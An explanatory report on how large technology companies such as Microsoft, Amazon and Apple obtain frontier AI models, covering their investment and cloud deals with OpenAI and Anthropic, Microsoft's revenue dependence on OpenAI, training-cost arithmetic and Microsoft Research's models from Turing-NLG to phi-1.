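# Microsoft, Amazon and other large technology companies as developers of frontier AI

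## The companies, and the ways they get a frontier model

Several of the world's largest technology companies build large AI models but earn their money from other businesses. Microsoft sells business software and cloud computing, the rental of servers and storage over the internet. Amazon is an online retailer that also sells cloud computing through Amazon Web Services (AWS). Apple sells phones and computers, Nvidia sells chips for training and running AI, and IBM sells software, mainframes and consulting. The South Korean electronics group LG, search company Naver and telecoms operator SK Telecom also have their own model programmes, as do the Japanese telecoms groups NTT and SoftBank. Many of these companies also fund, host or hire from specialist labs, above all OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Google, which earns most of its money from advertising, also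 trains leading models. It competes with these companies and supplies one of them, Apple.

These companies all want a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability of its time. Whether a model qualifies depends a good deal on the test. When Amazon released its model Ergo on 1 December 2026, Amazon (2026) reported a score of 74.2% on DeepSWE, a public coding benchmark, against 71.3% for Anthropic's Opus 5.5. On software tasks from Amazon's own businesses, which the company kept out of the training data, Ergo scored 65.4 and Opus 5.5 scored 85.3. Amazon ran both tests itself. The private tasks are probably the better guide, because Amazon chose them and its model still lost by about 20 points. On those tasks, Ergo ranked above the previous generation of closed models and well below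 the current one.

### Why each company wants control of a model

Microsoft builds its own models because it depends heavily on OpenAI. OpenAI brought it $10 billion in the three months to 30 September 2026, about 11% of its revenue and more than it made from Xbox or from search and advertising, as Bishop reports in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (2026). OpenAI accounts for a much larger share of Microsoft's AI revenue, about 70% according to an analysis of Microsoft's filings that Corden relays in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI is also Microsoft's supplier and competitor. In Foley's *Microsoft 2.5* (2026), Ali Farhadi, who leads Microsoft's Superintelligence team, describes the long-term mission as self-sufficiency. Price is another reason. Microsoft AI, the company's model-building unit, argues in *Seven new world class models at scalable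 price-performance* (2026) that customers want models cheap enough to run around the clock in agents, which are programs that work through long tasks on their own.

Amazon's position is different because it earns money whenever somebody runs a model on its servers, regardless of who made it. It can give a model away and still profit from running it, as Fried points out in *Amazon is entering the AI price wars* (2026), and it can design the model and its own Trainium chips together to make AWS an attractive place to run the model. Amazon also has a lot of capacity to fill. *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet* (Herrera, 2026) gives a capital spending forecast of $220 billion for 2026. Matt Wood, the chief AI and technology officer of AWS, also told Fried that the market lacked a capable open model from a trusted American organisation. A Forrester analyst told Herrera that Ergo keeps Amazon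 competitive but doesn't put it ahead of anyone.

Apple needs some models small enough to run on a phone, and larger ones that can run on Private Cloud Compute, its server system. Apple promises that this system does not store user data or share it with anyone, including Apple. A model designed for general cloud customers would need a lot of rework to meet either condition.

Nvidia benefits from good free models because they give people another reason to buy its chips. IBM's customers include banks and governments that want to know what went into a model and to run it on their own premises. The Korean and Japanese companies want models that work well in their own languages and that no American or Chinese supplier can withdraw.

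### How developers make a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model a large body of text and has it predict each next token. After each batch of text, software adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers, also called weights, that determine its output) to make the correct tokens slightly more probable. After trillions of tokens, the result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not reliably follow instructions.

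Post-training shapes how a model behaves. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on examples of good answers. They also train it on people's preferences between pairs of answers, and they use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task many times and gets a reward when, for example, its code passes the tests. Apple's approach is fairly typical. It pre-trained a common foundation for all five of its third-generation models on TPUs, Google's AI chips, then applied supervised fine-tuning and several stages of reinforcement learning.

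Models can write some of the training text, which is then called synthetic data. Apple's mixture includes it alongside public, licensed and purchased material. Distillation is a closely related method in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, passing on some of a stronger model's skill at a fraction of the cost. MacStories' *The Third Generation of Apple’s Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced* describes Apple's cloud models as "refined" with Google frontier data. If that data consists of answers from Google's models, the process is distillation.

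The last step is deployment. The developer compresses the model, usually by storing each parameter with fewer bits, adds filters for unwanted requests and answers, and connects it to a product. Every answer then uses computing time. Running the model this way is called inference, and for a popular product it can eventually cost more than training.

A rule of thumb gives the size of the pre-training bill:

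**C ≈ 6 × N × D**

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

Training a hypothetical model with 10 billion active parameters on 2 trillion tokens would take C ≈ 6 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 10¹² = 1.2 × 10²³ operations. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need 3 × 10⁸ seconds, or nine and a half years. A thousand such chips would finish in about three and a half days, and at $2 per chip-hour the run would cost about $167,000. A real programme costs more because the formula leaves out failed runs, experiments, salaries and the reinforcement learning that follows.

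Most large models now use a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, so only some of the parameters are active at any time. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, of which 55 billion are active, according to Fried. Microsoft's MAI-Base-2 has 2.8 trillion, of which 80 billion are active, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026). The computation needed for training scales with the number of active parameters, while the memory needed scales with the total. If all of MAI-Base-2's parameters were active, each training token would need 35 times as much computation.

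According to the same report, Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, told staff that MAI-Base-2 beat the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 with a quarter of the training compute. By the formula, such a saving has to come from fewer active parameters, fewer tokens or both. Suleyman relied on confidential knowledge of OpenAI's models, so outsiders cannot check the claim or tell where the saving came from.

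### Four routes to a model

A company that wants a frontier model has four ways to get one:

- invest in a lab and license its work
- hire a lab's staff
- train its own model
- build on another developer's open weights

**Investing and licensing** is the quickest way to get a frontier model. Microsoft had committed $13 billion to OpenAI, had paid $11.8 billion of it by 31 March 2026, and held about 27% of the company, according to *What Microsoft’s 10-Q Says About OpenAI* (2026), om.co's reading of a quarterly filing. In return, Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. The licence is now non-exclusive, and OpenAI can sell through any cloud, according to OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*.

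Some of the money in such deals comes back through compute commitments, which are a lab's promises to buy a stated amount of cloud computing, often from its own investor. Microsoft put $5 billion into Anthropic in November 2025, and Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, as reported in IT之家's *微软Anthropic投资录得32亿美元收益，而OpenAI减记6亿美元* (2026). The net cost can therefore be far below the headline figure, at least if the lab can pay. The investor can put a leading model into its products at once, but the deal's weakness is that the lab decides what to train next, when to release it and whom else to supply.

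**Hiring** usually means recruiting researchers one by one, but in a licence-and-hire deal a company pays a startup for a licence and employs most of its staff, without buying the startup. Microsoft did this with Inflection in March 2024, reportedly for about $650 million, which is how Suleyman joined Microsoft. Such a deal costs much less than a large stake in OpenAI, and the new employer directs all of the team's work. But the team brings know-how and, at best, an ageing model. It still needs chips, data and time, and its members can leave. Microsoft's new unit did not release a large language model of its own until August 2025.

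**Training its own model** gives a company the most control over the data, design, release date and safety tests. It also takes the longest to produce results. Wood told Fried that Amazon began building the "production line" behind Ergo roughly 11 months before the launch, and Amazon had already been training earlier models for years. The full cost is hard to isolate because the same data centres serve paying customers. The company also risks ending up with a worse model than a supplier would have sold it, as results on Amazon's private coding tasks suggest.

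**Building on open weights** means starting from a model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run under a licence. The builder avoids most of the cost of pre-training but pays for post-training and inference. In 2025, SK Telecom built A.X 4.0 on Qwen 2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The builder can alter the model, run it privately and keep it permanently, but usually cannot inspect the original training data and has no say in whether there will be a next version or what it will be like. Fried notes that open models from American developers trail the frontier, though they help some businesses cut costs. Free weights can also be expensive to run. At one byte per parameter, Ergo fills 1.1 terabytes of memory, so a user needs a whole server of AI chips.

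Most companies use more than one route. Amazon trains Ergo and still sells access to Anthropic's models and to Chinese ones. Apple falls somewhere between licensing a model and training one. It calls its models custom-built "in collaboration with Google", and *Apple Reveals New AI Architecture Built Around Google Gemini Models* (Charlton, 2026) reports that they use the technologies behind Google's Gemini family. Apple decides where the models run and what they do in its products, but it relies on a competitor for the core technology.

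### Two kinds of safety work

"AI safety" at these companies covers two jobs that have little in common day to day.

The companies write and apply product rules on fairness, privacy and content. Staff check whether a feature repeats stereotypes, leaks personal data or produces text that the company would be ashamed of. Apple's account of its models is almost entirely about this work. It lists four principles and a taxonomy of sensitive content, and describes separate guardrail models for different languages. It also says native speakers help refine Apple's red-teaming, the practice of deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm before others do. A responsible AI office writes and applies such rules. Microsoft set up its Office of Responsible AI in 2019, and in September 2026 its model-building unit, Microsoft AI, opened a public consultation on *Humanist AI in practice* (2026),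 a code of conduct for its own models.

The other job is testing whether a model has dangerous capabilities, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer networks, or speed up AI research beyond anyone's ability to supervise it. In Abhijith M B's *Really, really nervous* (2026), Suleyman calls AI that improves AI a dangerous capability. A company that does this testing may publish a frontier safety framework, a policy that names such capabilities, explains how the company tests for them and sets out what it will do if a model has them. Microsoft and Amazon both published one in February 2025.

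A model can pass a check for fairness and content but fail one for dangerous capabilities. Microsoft AI advertises MAI Cyber 2 Flash, a model for defending code, as better than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a cybersecurity benchmark at under 2% of the cost per task. This breaks no rule about fairness or content, but a capability tester would want to know what an attacker could do with the same skill at the same price.

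Many product rules are filters around the model, and anyone who downloads open weights can leave the filters off or retrain the model to stop refusing. The model keeps its capabilities, and the developer cannot recall it. A company that releases weights therefore has to test the model's capabilities before release, while a company that only rents out access can still restrict or withdraw it later.

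The table gives the position in December 2026. Its last column lists published rules where they are easier to identify than an office.

| Company | Main models | Main outside stakes | Responsible AI office or rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | MAI, Phi | OpenAI (about 27%), Anthropic | Office of Responsible AI |
| Amazon | Ergo, Nova | Anthropic, OpenAI | Responsible AI teams within AWS |
| Apple | Apple Foundation Models | None of this kind; works with Google | Four published principles |
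| Nvidia | Nemotron | OpenAI, Anthropic | Trustworthy AI programme |
| IBM | Granite | None of comparable size | AI Ethics Board |
| LG, Naver, SK Telecom | EXAONE, HyperCLOVA X, A.X | SK Telecom in Anthropic (bought 2023) | LG: AI ethics principles; Naver: AI safety framework |
| NTT, SoftBank | tsuzumi, Sarashina | SoftBank in OpenAI | NTT: AI charter; SoftBank: AI ethics policy |

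## Stakes in outside labs, and Microsoft's move away from relying on OpenAI

The contracts for stakes in outside labs have grown more complicated since Microsoft signed the first big one in 2019, but they follow a common pattern.

### How a deal works

1. The investor promises the lab money, usually in instalments. Part of it may be cloud credit, which the lab can spend only on the investor's servers.
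2. The lab makes a compute commitment in return, often for much more than it receives.
3. The investor builds or rents data centres to meet the commitment. As the lab uses them, the investor bills the lab and records the bills as revenue.
4. The investor gets the lab's models, either under a licence to put them into its own products or as something to sell to its cloud customers. The contract sets how the two sides divide those sales.
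5. The investor also holds equity, so it gains or loses as the lab's value changes.

Suppose an investor puts $5 billion into a lab, and the lab spends all of it on the investor's cloud services, which cost the investor $3 billion to provide. The investor reports $5 billion of revenue and $2 billion of profit. But it has $3 billion less cash than when it started, and it holds shares it bought for $5 billion. If a customer had spent its own $5 billion instead, the investor would have gained $2 billion in cash. The deal is therefore as good as an ordinary sale only if the shares are worth what the investor paid for them.

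### Microsoft and OpenAI, 2019 to 2026

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. OpenAI made Azure, Microsoft's cloud, its exclusive cloud provider and made Microsoft its preferred partner for selling its technology. OpenAI's aim was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Unusually, Microsoft's licence excluded anything from the point at which OpenAI's board decided the company had reached AGI. This was meant to keep the most powerful systems under the control of a non-profit board, but it also meant that OpenAI could in principle end Microsoft's access to new technology by declaring that it had reached AGI.

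In January 2023, two months after the launch of ChatGPT, Microsoft announced a much larger investment in OpenAI, reportedly of about $10 billion. Azure remained OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and Microsoft built OpenAI's models into its own software and sold access to them through Azure. OpenAI paid Microsoft 20% of its revenue, and Microsoft paid OpenAI a share of what it earned by reselling the models. The contract limited how far Microsoft could pursue AGI by itself, which is a large part of why its own model programme started late.

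The companies rewrote the contract on 28 October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a more conventional for-profit company. That restructuring gave Microsoft its 27% stake, as PYMNTS's *Microsoft’s AI Bet Keeps Paying Off Across Cloud, Copilot and Code* reports. The other main changes were:

- An independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI.
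- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032 and include models made after AGI.
- Microsoft could pursue AGI alone or with other partners.
- OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's cloud business.

After October, a panel's verification of AGI would still end the revenue share and Azure's exclusive right to sell access to OpenAI's models for use in other companies' software. Billions of dollars for both Microsoft and OpenAI therefore depended on how the panel interpreted a vague term.

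The exclusivity came under strain within months. In February 2026 Amazon and OpenAI announced that AWS would be the only outside cloud to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing teams of agents. According to Foley (2026) in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but took no legal action. She interprets the next amendment, on 27 April 2026, as Microsoft approving what OpenAI was already doing.

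Under the April terms, which OpenAI (2026) published, Microsoft's licence became non-exclusive and OpenAI could sell on any cloud. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a revenue share. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap, regardless of OpenAI's technological progress. Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) gives the percentage as 20 and reports that the companies did not disclose the cap. OpenAI's products still launch first on Azure, unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support the capabilities they need.

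Microsoft gave up its most valuable right, which was to be the only large cloud with OpenAI's models. In return it got fixed dates, so no board or panel can now cut off its licence or its revenue by announcing a scientific milestone. Microsoft still benefits when OpenAI wins a contract on Amazon's servers, both as a shareholder and, until payments reach the cap, through the revenue share. Wes Miller, an analyst whom Foley quotes, adds that the looser terms should help with regulators who worried about customers being locked in. He also takes the amendment as an admission that neither company clearly leads any more.

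### Amazon's stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI

Amazon first invested in Anthropic, agreeing in September 2023 to put in up to $4 billion and adding another $4 billion in November 2024. It took a minority stake without a board seat. Anthropic made AWS its main cloud provider and later its main training partner. AWS sells Claude through Bedrock, its service for renting models from several developers. Amazon also uses Claude in Alexa+, the newer version of its voice assistant.

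The chips matter as much to Amazon as the models do. Nvidia's chips are expensive but have mature software, so a cloud company with its own chip needs at least one demanding customer willing to put up with its problems. Anthropic agreed to train on Trainium and help Amazon's engineers improve it. In October 2025 Amazon opened Project Rainier, a cluster of nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips for Anthropic, and said it expected Claude to be running on more than a million of them by the end of the year.

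Amazon and Anthropic enlarged their deal in April 2026. Amazon invested another $5 billion and offered up to $20 billion more. Anthropic committed to spend over $100 billion on AWS technology in ten years and secured up to 5 gigawatts of capacity, each gigawatt being roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. If Amazon pays everything it has offered, its total investment will be $33 billion, about a third of what Anthropic has promised to spend.

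Amazon was a supplier to OpenAI before it became an investor. OpenAI signed a seven-year, $38 billion contract for AWS computing in November 2025. In February 2026 Amazon announced a $50 billion investment in OpenAI, of which $35 billion depended on conditions. OpenAI also expanded its AWS contract by $100 billion over eight years and planned to use 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity. By the end of July Amazon had paid the full $50 billion and held roughly 5% of OpenAI, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*, which cites the Financial Times.

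Microsoft had paid $11.9 billion by then for its 27% stake. Amazon paid about 23 times as much per percentage point of OpenAI. Microsoft risked at least its early money before ChatGPT had shown there was a mass market. Amazon bought a small share of an established company and, probably more important to it, gained a very large customer for Trainium. Amazon now makes money from both of the leading independent labs, but it cannot stop either from selling through its competitors.

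### Microsoft and Nvidia in Anthropic

In November 2025 Microsoft committed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia committed up to $10 billion. Invest24, citing CNBC, reported that the deal valued Anthropic at about $350 billion, up from $183 billion two months earlier. The deal made Claude the only frontier model available on the three largest clouds, those of Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

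The $30 billion of Azure capacity that Anthropic promised to buy in return runs on Nvidia's chips. The money Nvidia invests in Anthropic can therefore go to Microsoft as cloud fees, then back to Nvidia as payment for hardware. Both payments buy something real, but the same dollars can be counted once as investment and twice as revenue.

| Investor and lab | Money from the investor | Computing the lab promised to buy | What else the investor gets |
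|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, OpenAI | $13 billion committed | $250 billion on Azure, from October 2025 | About 27%; licence to 2032; capped revenue share to 2030 |
| Amazon, Anthropic | $13 billion, with up to $20 billion more | Over $100 billion on AWS in ten years | Minority stake; Claude on Bedrock; a leading user for Trainium |
| Amazon, OpenAI | $50 billion | $138 billion on AWS | About 5%; sole outside distribution of Frontier |
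| Microsoft, Anthropic | Up to $5 billion | $30 billion on Azure | Minority stake; Claude in Microsoft's products |
| Nvidia, Anthropic | Up to $10 billion | None directly; the Azure capacity uses Nvidia chips | Minority stake; chip sales |

### Who picks the model in Microsoft's products

Microsoft's AI products began as ways to use OpenAI's models. Several now offer a choice of models, and who chooses depends on the product.

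GitHub Copilot, an assistant for programmers, started in 2021 on an OpenAI model. In October 2024 GitHub, which Microsoft owns, let programmers choose models from Anthropic and Google as well. It later added a setting that chooses a model automatically. Programmers quickly notice when one model writes better code and can switch to it in a few seconds, so OpenAI has to compete for this business with every release.

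Microsoft picks the default model for each feature of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Excel and other office software, and each customer's administrators decide which suppliers to allow. Microsoft added Claude in September 2025, first in Researcher, an agent that writes long reports, and in Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents. Administrators initially had to turn it on. In January 2026 Microsoft made Claude available by default to most business customers, though not in the EU or the UK. Changing the default probably moves more work between labs than offering a menu of models does, because most users never think about the model and few will look for the menu.

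Foundry, Microsoft's service for companies that build their own AI software, has a catalogue of thousands of models. Developers can pick one themselves or use a router, a small model that reads each request and forwards it to a suitable larger one. The router can send simple questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. This saves customers money and makes them much less dependent on any one lab.

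Microsoft has also moved some work to its own MAI models, beginning with certain text requests in the consumer version of Copilot and with image generation. These models give Microsoft some bargaining power even where OpenAI's or Anthropic's models are better.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much work OpenAI has lost through these changes, because Microsoft reports revenue by product rather than by model. Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's models and no longer pays OpenAI a revenue share, but it has to pay for Claude, so it has a financial reason to keep using OpenAI's models wherever they do the job about as well.

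David Berry, another analyst whom Foley quotes, thinks the looser arrangement favours Microsoft because it can offer whichever models are best, while OpenAI "has to be the best of the best to attract cloud providers". That seems right about Microsoft as a buyer of models, but its business selling computing has become more dependent on OpenAI over the same period.

### The dependence in numbers

Microsoft first disclosed its revenue from OpenAI in its accounts for fiscal 2026, the year to 30 June. The figure was $24.1 billion, including revenue-share payments, according to Prior's *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (2026). That was 7.3% of Microsoft's total revenue, which was $331.8 billion according to its *Form 10-K* (2026), the company's annual report to the US regulator.

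In the next quarter, OpenAI accounted for $10 billion, or 10.8%, of Microsoft's $92.3 billion in revenue, up from an average of $6.0 billion a quarter over the previous four quarters. Microsoft's annual report, one quarter earlier, had said that no single customer accounted for more than 10% of revenue.

OpenAI's share of Microsoft's growth is even larger. Microsoft's quarterly revenue rose by $14.6 billion in a year, from $77.7 billion in the September 2025 quarter (BitcoinMiningStock, *Microsoft Corporation Q1 FY2026 Earnings Call*). If OpenAI's bills rose through fiscal 2026, its bill for that earlier quarter was below the $6.0 billion average, so OpenAI accounted for at least $4 billion of the increase, or more than a quarter.

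Future sales depend on OpenAI even more. At the end of December 2025 Microsoft had a backlog of $625 billion in cloud and software business that customers had contracted for but Microsoft had not yet delivered. Foley reports that OpenAI accounted for 45% of it, which is about $281 billion. The backlog had grown by $233 billion from $392 billion three months earlier, an increase smaller than OpenAI's $250 billion commitment. It had reached $677 billion by September 2026, according to AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*.

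None of these figures shows what Microsoft earns from OpenAI after costs. Microsoft discloses neither its profit margin on this business nor how the total divides between Azure bills and revenue share, as both Prior and 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026) point out. The split matters because revenue share costs Microsoft almost nothing to collect, while Azure computing needs chips, buildings and electricity.

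### Is it really 70% of AI revenue?

Newsquawk's *Microsoft (MSFT) says AI sales mostly come from OpenAI, according to disclosures* repeats the analysts' 70% estimate, and Microsoft has published enough to check it roughly.

In April 2026 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors that the company's AI business had passed an annual run rate (recent revenue scaled up to twelve months) of $37 billion, up 123% in a year. The $24.1 billion is 65% of that, but it is a full year's total, while the run rate is based on sales late in the year, when they were higher.

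A fairer test is to estimate AI revenue for the whole fiscal year. Growth of 123% a year is about 22% a quarter, because 1.22⁴ is roughly 2.23. If the $37 billion describes the quarter to March, AI revenue in that quarter was about $9.2 billion. Applying the 22% rate to the other quarters gives $6.2 billion, $7.6 billion, $9.2 billion and $11.3 billion, or $34.3 billion for the year. The $24.1 billion is about 70% of that total.

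So the analysts' figure holds up, at least on these assumptions. Two of them could easily be wrong:

- Nadella's run rate may describe the end of March alone, not the quarter. Revenue for the year would then be nearer $31 billion and OpenAI's share about 78%.
- The $24.1 billion includes revenue share, which Microsoft may leave out of its AI figure. If, say, $4 billion of the total was revenue share, OpenAI's part falls to $20.1 billion, or 59%.

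Microsoft 365 Copilot sales are another way to check OpenAI's share. If it is 70%, everything else came to only about $10 billion. *Microsoft Profit Jumps 31% to $35.8 Billion as AI, Cloud Drive Growth* (Open Magazine, 2026) reports that Microsoft had 30 million Copilot seats by July 2026. At the list price of $30 a month, those would bring in $10.8 billion a year, slightly more than the whole remainder. But Microsoft had far fewer seats for most of the year, and big customers rarely pay list price, so actual Copilot revenue may have been half that. That would leave about $5 billion for GitHub Copilot, Anthropic's Azure bills and every other company that uses AI on Azure. This is possible but looks a little low, so OpenAI's true share may be somewhat under 70%.

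OpenAI's share of the AI revenue does not seem to be falling. If the AI business kept growing at 22% a quarter, it brought in about $13.8 billion in the quarter to September 2026, and OpenAI's $10 billion was 72% of that.

### The charge that the money is circular

Critics argue that investors in labs are partly paying themselves. Newsquawk argues that Microsoft finances some of its own AI revenue, because its largest AI customer is a company that it partly owns and has promised money to. Similar arrangements in earlier technology booms led investors to doubt how long the revenue would last. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission found that partnerships between cloud companies and AI labs required the labs to spend much of the investment on the investor's own cloud.

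The charge that Microsoft's recent revenue from OpenAI is literally its own investment coming back is weak. Microsoft had paid $11.7 billion of its $13 billion commitment by the end of December 2025, according to Game Industry Library (2026), and $11.9 billion by the end of June 2026, according to CentrumXP's *Microsoft wyjawia, ile zarobił na partnerstwie z OpenAI*. In those six months, OpenAI probably ran up more than $12 billion in bills from Microsoft, so the additional $0.2 billion would have covered less than 2% of them even if all of it came back. Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI in fiscal 2026 was also about twice the total it had invested.

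OpenAI has to get the rest from its own customers or from other investors, and several of those investors also sell to it. Amazon is the clearest case. If OpenAI spreads its $100 billion of additional AWS spending evenly, it will spend $12.5 billion a year, so Amazon's $50 billion would cover the first four years. OpenAI has also discussed up to $250 billion of funding support from Nvidia to help it lease a data centre in Ohio, according to AskFuzz's summary of CNBC reporting. Because OpenAI can also use Amazon's money to pay Microsoft for Azure, no single company's accounts can show the full extent of this circular funding.

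Microsoft's accounting makes it harder to see its whole relationship with OpenAI. OpenAI's Azure bill counts towards Microsoft's revenue and operating profit, while Microsoft's share of OpenAI's losses, which the same bill helps to cause, appears further down the income statement under other income. In fiscal 2025 Microsoft recorded $4.8 billion of net losses on OpenAI there and excluded them from its adjusted earnings. In fiscal 2026 it recorded a $6.5 billion net gain, mainly because the restructuring changed the value of its stake, and excluded that too. The treatment is consistent, but an investor who reads only the adjusted figures sees the sales to OpenAI without the cost of owning part of it.

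Microsoft has responded to the worry about concentration on its earnings calls. In January 2026 its executives said that OpenAI had signed a multi-year contract and that the other 55% of the backlog came from many industries, regions and products and had grown 28% in a year, according to Statementdog's *微軟 (MSFT) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. That 55% is about $344 billion. Three months earlier, Nadella had argued that big early contracts help Microsoft build at scale and that its data centres can serve other customers. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, added that Microsoft can match construction to the delivery dates in its contracts, according to Statementdog's *微軟 (MSFT) 2026 Q1 法說會逐字稿*.

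Nadella's point about other customers is strong while computing is scarce. Hood said on the same call that a shortage of capacity was holding back Azure's sales, so other customers would probably have taken much of what OpenAI used. The point is weaker in the situation that worries critics, where OpenAI can't pay its bills. Other labs would probably be in trouble too, and Microsoft would be looking for customers at the same time as Amazon and other cloud providers.

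Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI is as good as ordinary revenue if its OpenAI shares are worth what it paid for them. By that test Microsoft has done very well. Its annual report values OpenAI and the other investments it accounts for in the same way at $12.0 billion in total. A 27% stake would be worth about $230 billion at the $852 billion valuation that AskFuzz gives for OpenAI. But Amazon helped set OpenAI's price in 2026, and it wanted OpenAI as a customer as well as an investment. The price may still be right, but it is weaker evidence of OpenAI's value than a price set by investors with nothing to sell.

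The revenue depends on whether people and companies buy enough from OpenAI. In February 2026, OpenAI told investors that it aimed to spend roughly $600 billion on computing by 2030. At the end of June it owed Microsoft $6.0 billion, or 91 days of Microsoft's sales to it at the year's average rate, while Microsoft's usual payment terms are 30 to 60 days. Rapid growth explains part of the gap because it made recent bills larger than average. The amount owed is therefore not good evidence that OpenAI is struggling to pay.

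Microsoft's longer commitments are a bigger risk. Its backlog had an average length of about two and a half years in March 2026, and servers last up to six. Its executives told analysts that most contracts for AI chips cover the chips' whole working life, but buildings last much longer than chips. Microsoft had also signed $196.6 billion of leases that had not yet started, mainly for data centres, with terms of up to 21 years (Microsoft, 2026).

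## Microsoft Research's language models, from Turing-NLG to Phi

When Microsoft put its first $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019, it was already working on its own large language models. It first tried to build the largest in the world. From 2023, a team at Microsoft Research instead trained small models on text that other models had written or selected.

### Building the largest model

In February 2020 Microsoft announced Turing-NLG, which had 17 billion parameters and was the largest language model published at the time. It came from Project Turing, an applied research group whose work went into Bing and Office. Microsoft reported record scores on two standard tests of text prediction. Only a small group of academics could try the model.

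The main obstacle was memory. The graphics processors (GPUs) that Microsoft used had 32 gigabytes each, and a model with more than about 1.3 billion parameters did not fit on one. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, worked out where the memory went. During training, each parameter takes up 16 bytes:

- 2 bytes for the parameter itself
- 2 bytes for its gradient, which gives the direction and size of the next adjustment
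- 12 bytes for the optimizer, the software that makes the adjustments (it keeps a more precise copy of the parameter and two running averages, at 4 bytes each)

The simplest way to train on many GPUs is to put a full copy of all this on every one and give each GPU different text. With 64 GPUs, that means 64 identical copies. ZeRO, short for Zero Redundancy Optimizer, has each GPU keep only a share. For a model with 7.5 billion parameters, the savings on 64 GPUs are:

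| What the GPUs split between them | Bytes per parameter on each of N GPUs | Memory per GPU when N = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 120 GB |
| Optimizer data | 4 + 12/N | 31.4 GB |
| Optimizer data and gradients | 2 + 14/N | 16.6 GB |
| Everything | 16/N | 1.9 GB |

Splitting the optimizer data and gradients adds no traffic between the GPUs. Splitting the parameters as well adds 50%, because each GPU has to fetch the parameters it doesn't store every time it uses them.

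Training Turing-NLG required 272 gigabytes of memory, or 16 bytes for each of its 17 billion parameters. Microsoft split each layer across four GPUs, which left 68 gigabytes on each, still twice what each could hold. Splitting only the optimizer data across the 64 groups of four GPUs, using a method called ZeRO, would bring that down to about 18 gigabytes. Microsoft says ZeRO made training three times as fast and let 256 GPUs do work that would otherwise have taken 1,024.

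In October 2021 Microsoft and Nvidia announced Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion parameters, three times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. One copy of the model occupied 280 GPUs, as Smith, Patwary and colleagues (2022) explain in *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*. The eight GPUs in each server split the work of each layer, and the 35 servers each held a different block of layers and passed results from one server to the next. Training on a batch of 3.9 million tokens took 44 seconds with 3,360 GPUs. At that speed, training on all 270 billion tokens would take about five weeks.

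The model beat GPT-3, usually by a small margin. With no worked examples in the prompt, it scored 80.2% against 78.9% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the likeliest next event, and 73.0% against 70.2% on Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. Its lead was much larger on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, where it scored 78.2% against 60.5%. The other gains were probably small partly because the model was trained on only half a token of text per parameter. DeepMind's Chinchilla study, published two months after the paper, found that about 20 tokens per parameter made the best use of training compute.

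### Textbooks instead of scale

Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Textbooks Are All You Need*, started from the complaint that most code on the internet is poor teaching material. Much of it depends on other files or does nothing more interesting than set up a menu. They trained phi-1, a model with 1.3 billion parameters that writes short Python functions, on less than 7 billion tokens of better material:

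1. They collected 35 billion tokens of Python code from public repositories and from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers.
2. GPT-4 rated about 100,000 samples for their educational value to a beginner. A much cheaper program learned to predict the ratings, and the team used it to pick out about 6 billion tokens.
3. GPT-3.5 wrote just under 1 billion tokens of textbooks. A model that gets the same request again and again writes much the same textbook, so the team varied the topic and the intended reader.
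4. GPT-3.5 also wrote about 880,000 short exercises with solutions, some 180 million tokens in all. This time the team varied the names of the functions.

Pre-training covered just over 50 billion tokens in about eight passes over the filtered code and textbooks, and took less than four days on eight GPUs. Fine-tuning on the exercises took another seven hours.

The main test was HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems from OpenAI. Phi-1 solved 29% of them after pre-training and 50.6% after further training on the exercises. StarCoder, an open model 12 times as large and trained on a trillion tokens, solved 33.6%, or 40.8% with a better prompt. GPT-3.5, which had generated phi-1's textbooks, solved 47%, and GPT-4 solved 67%.

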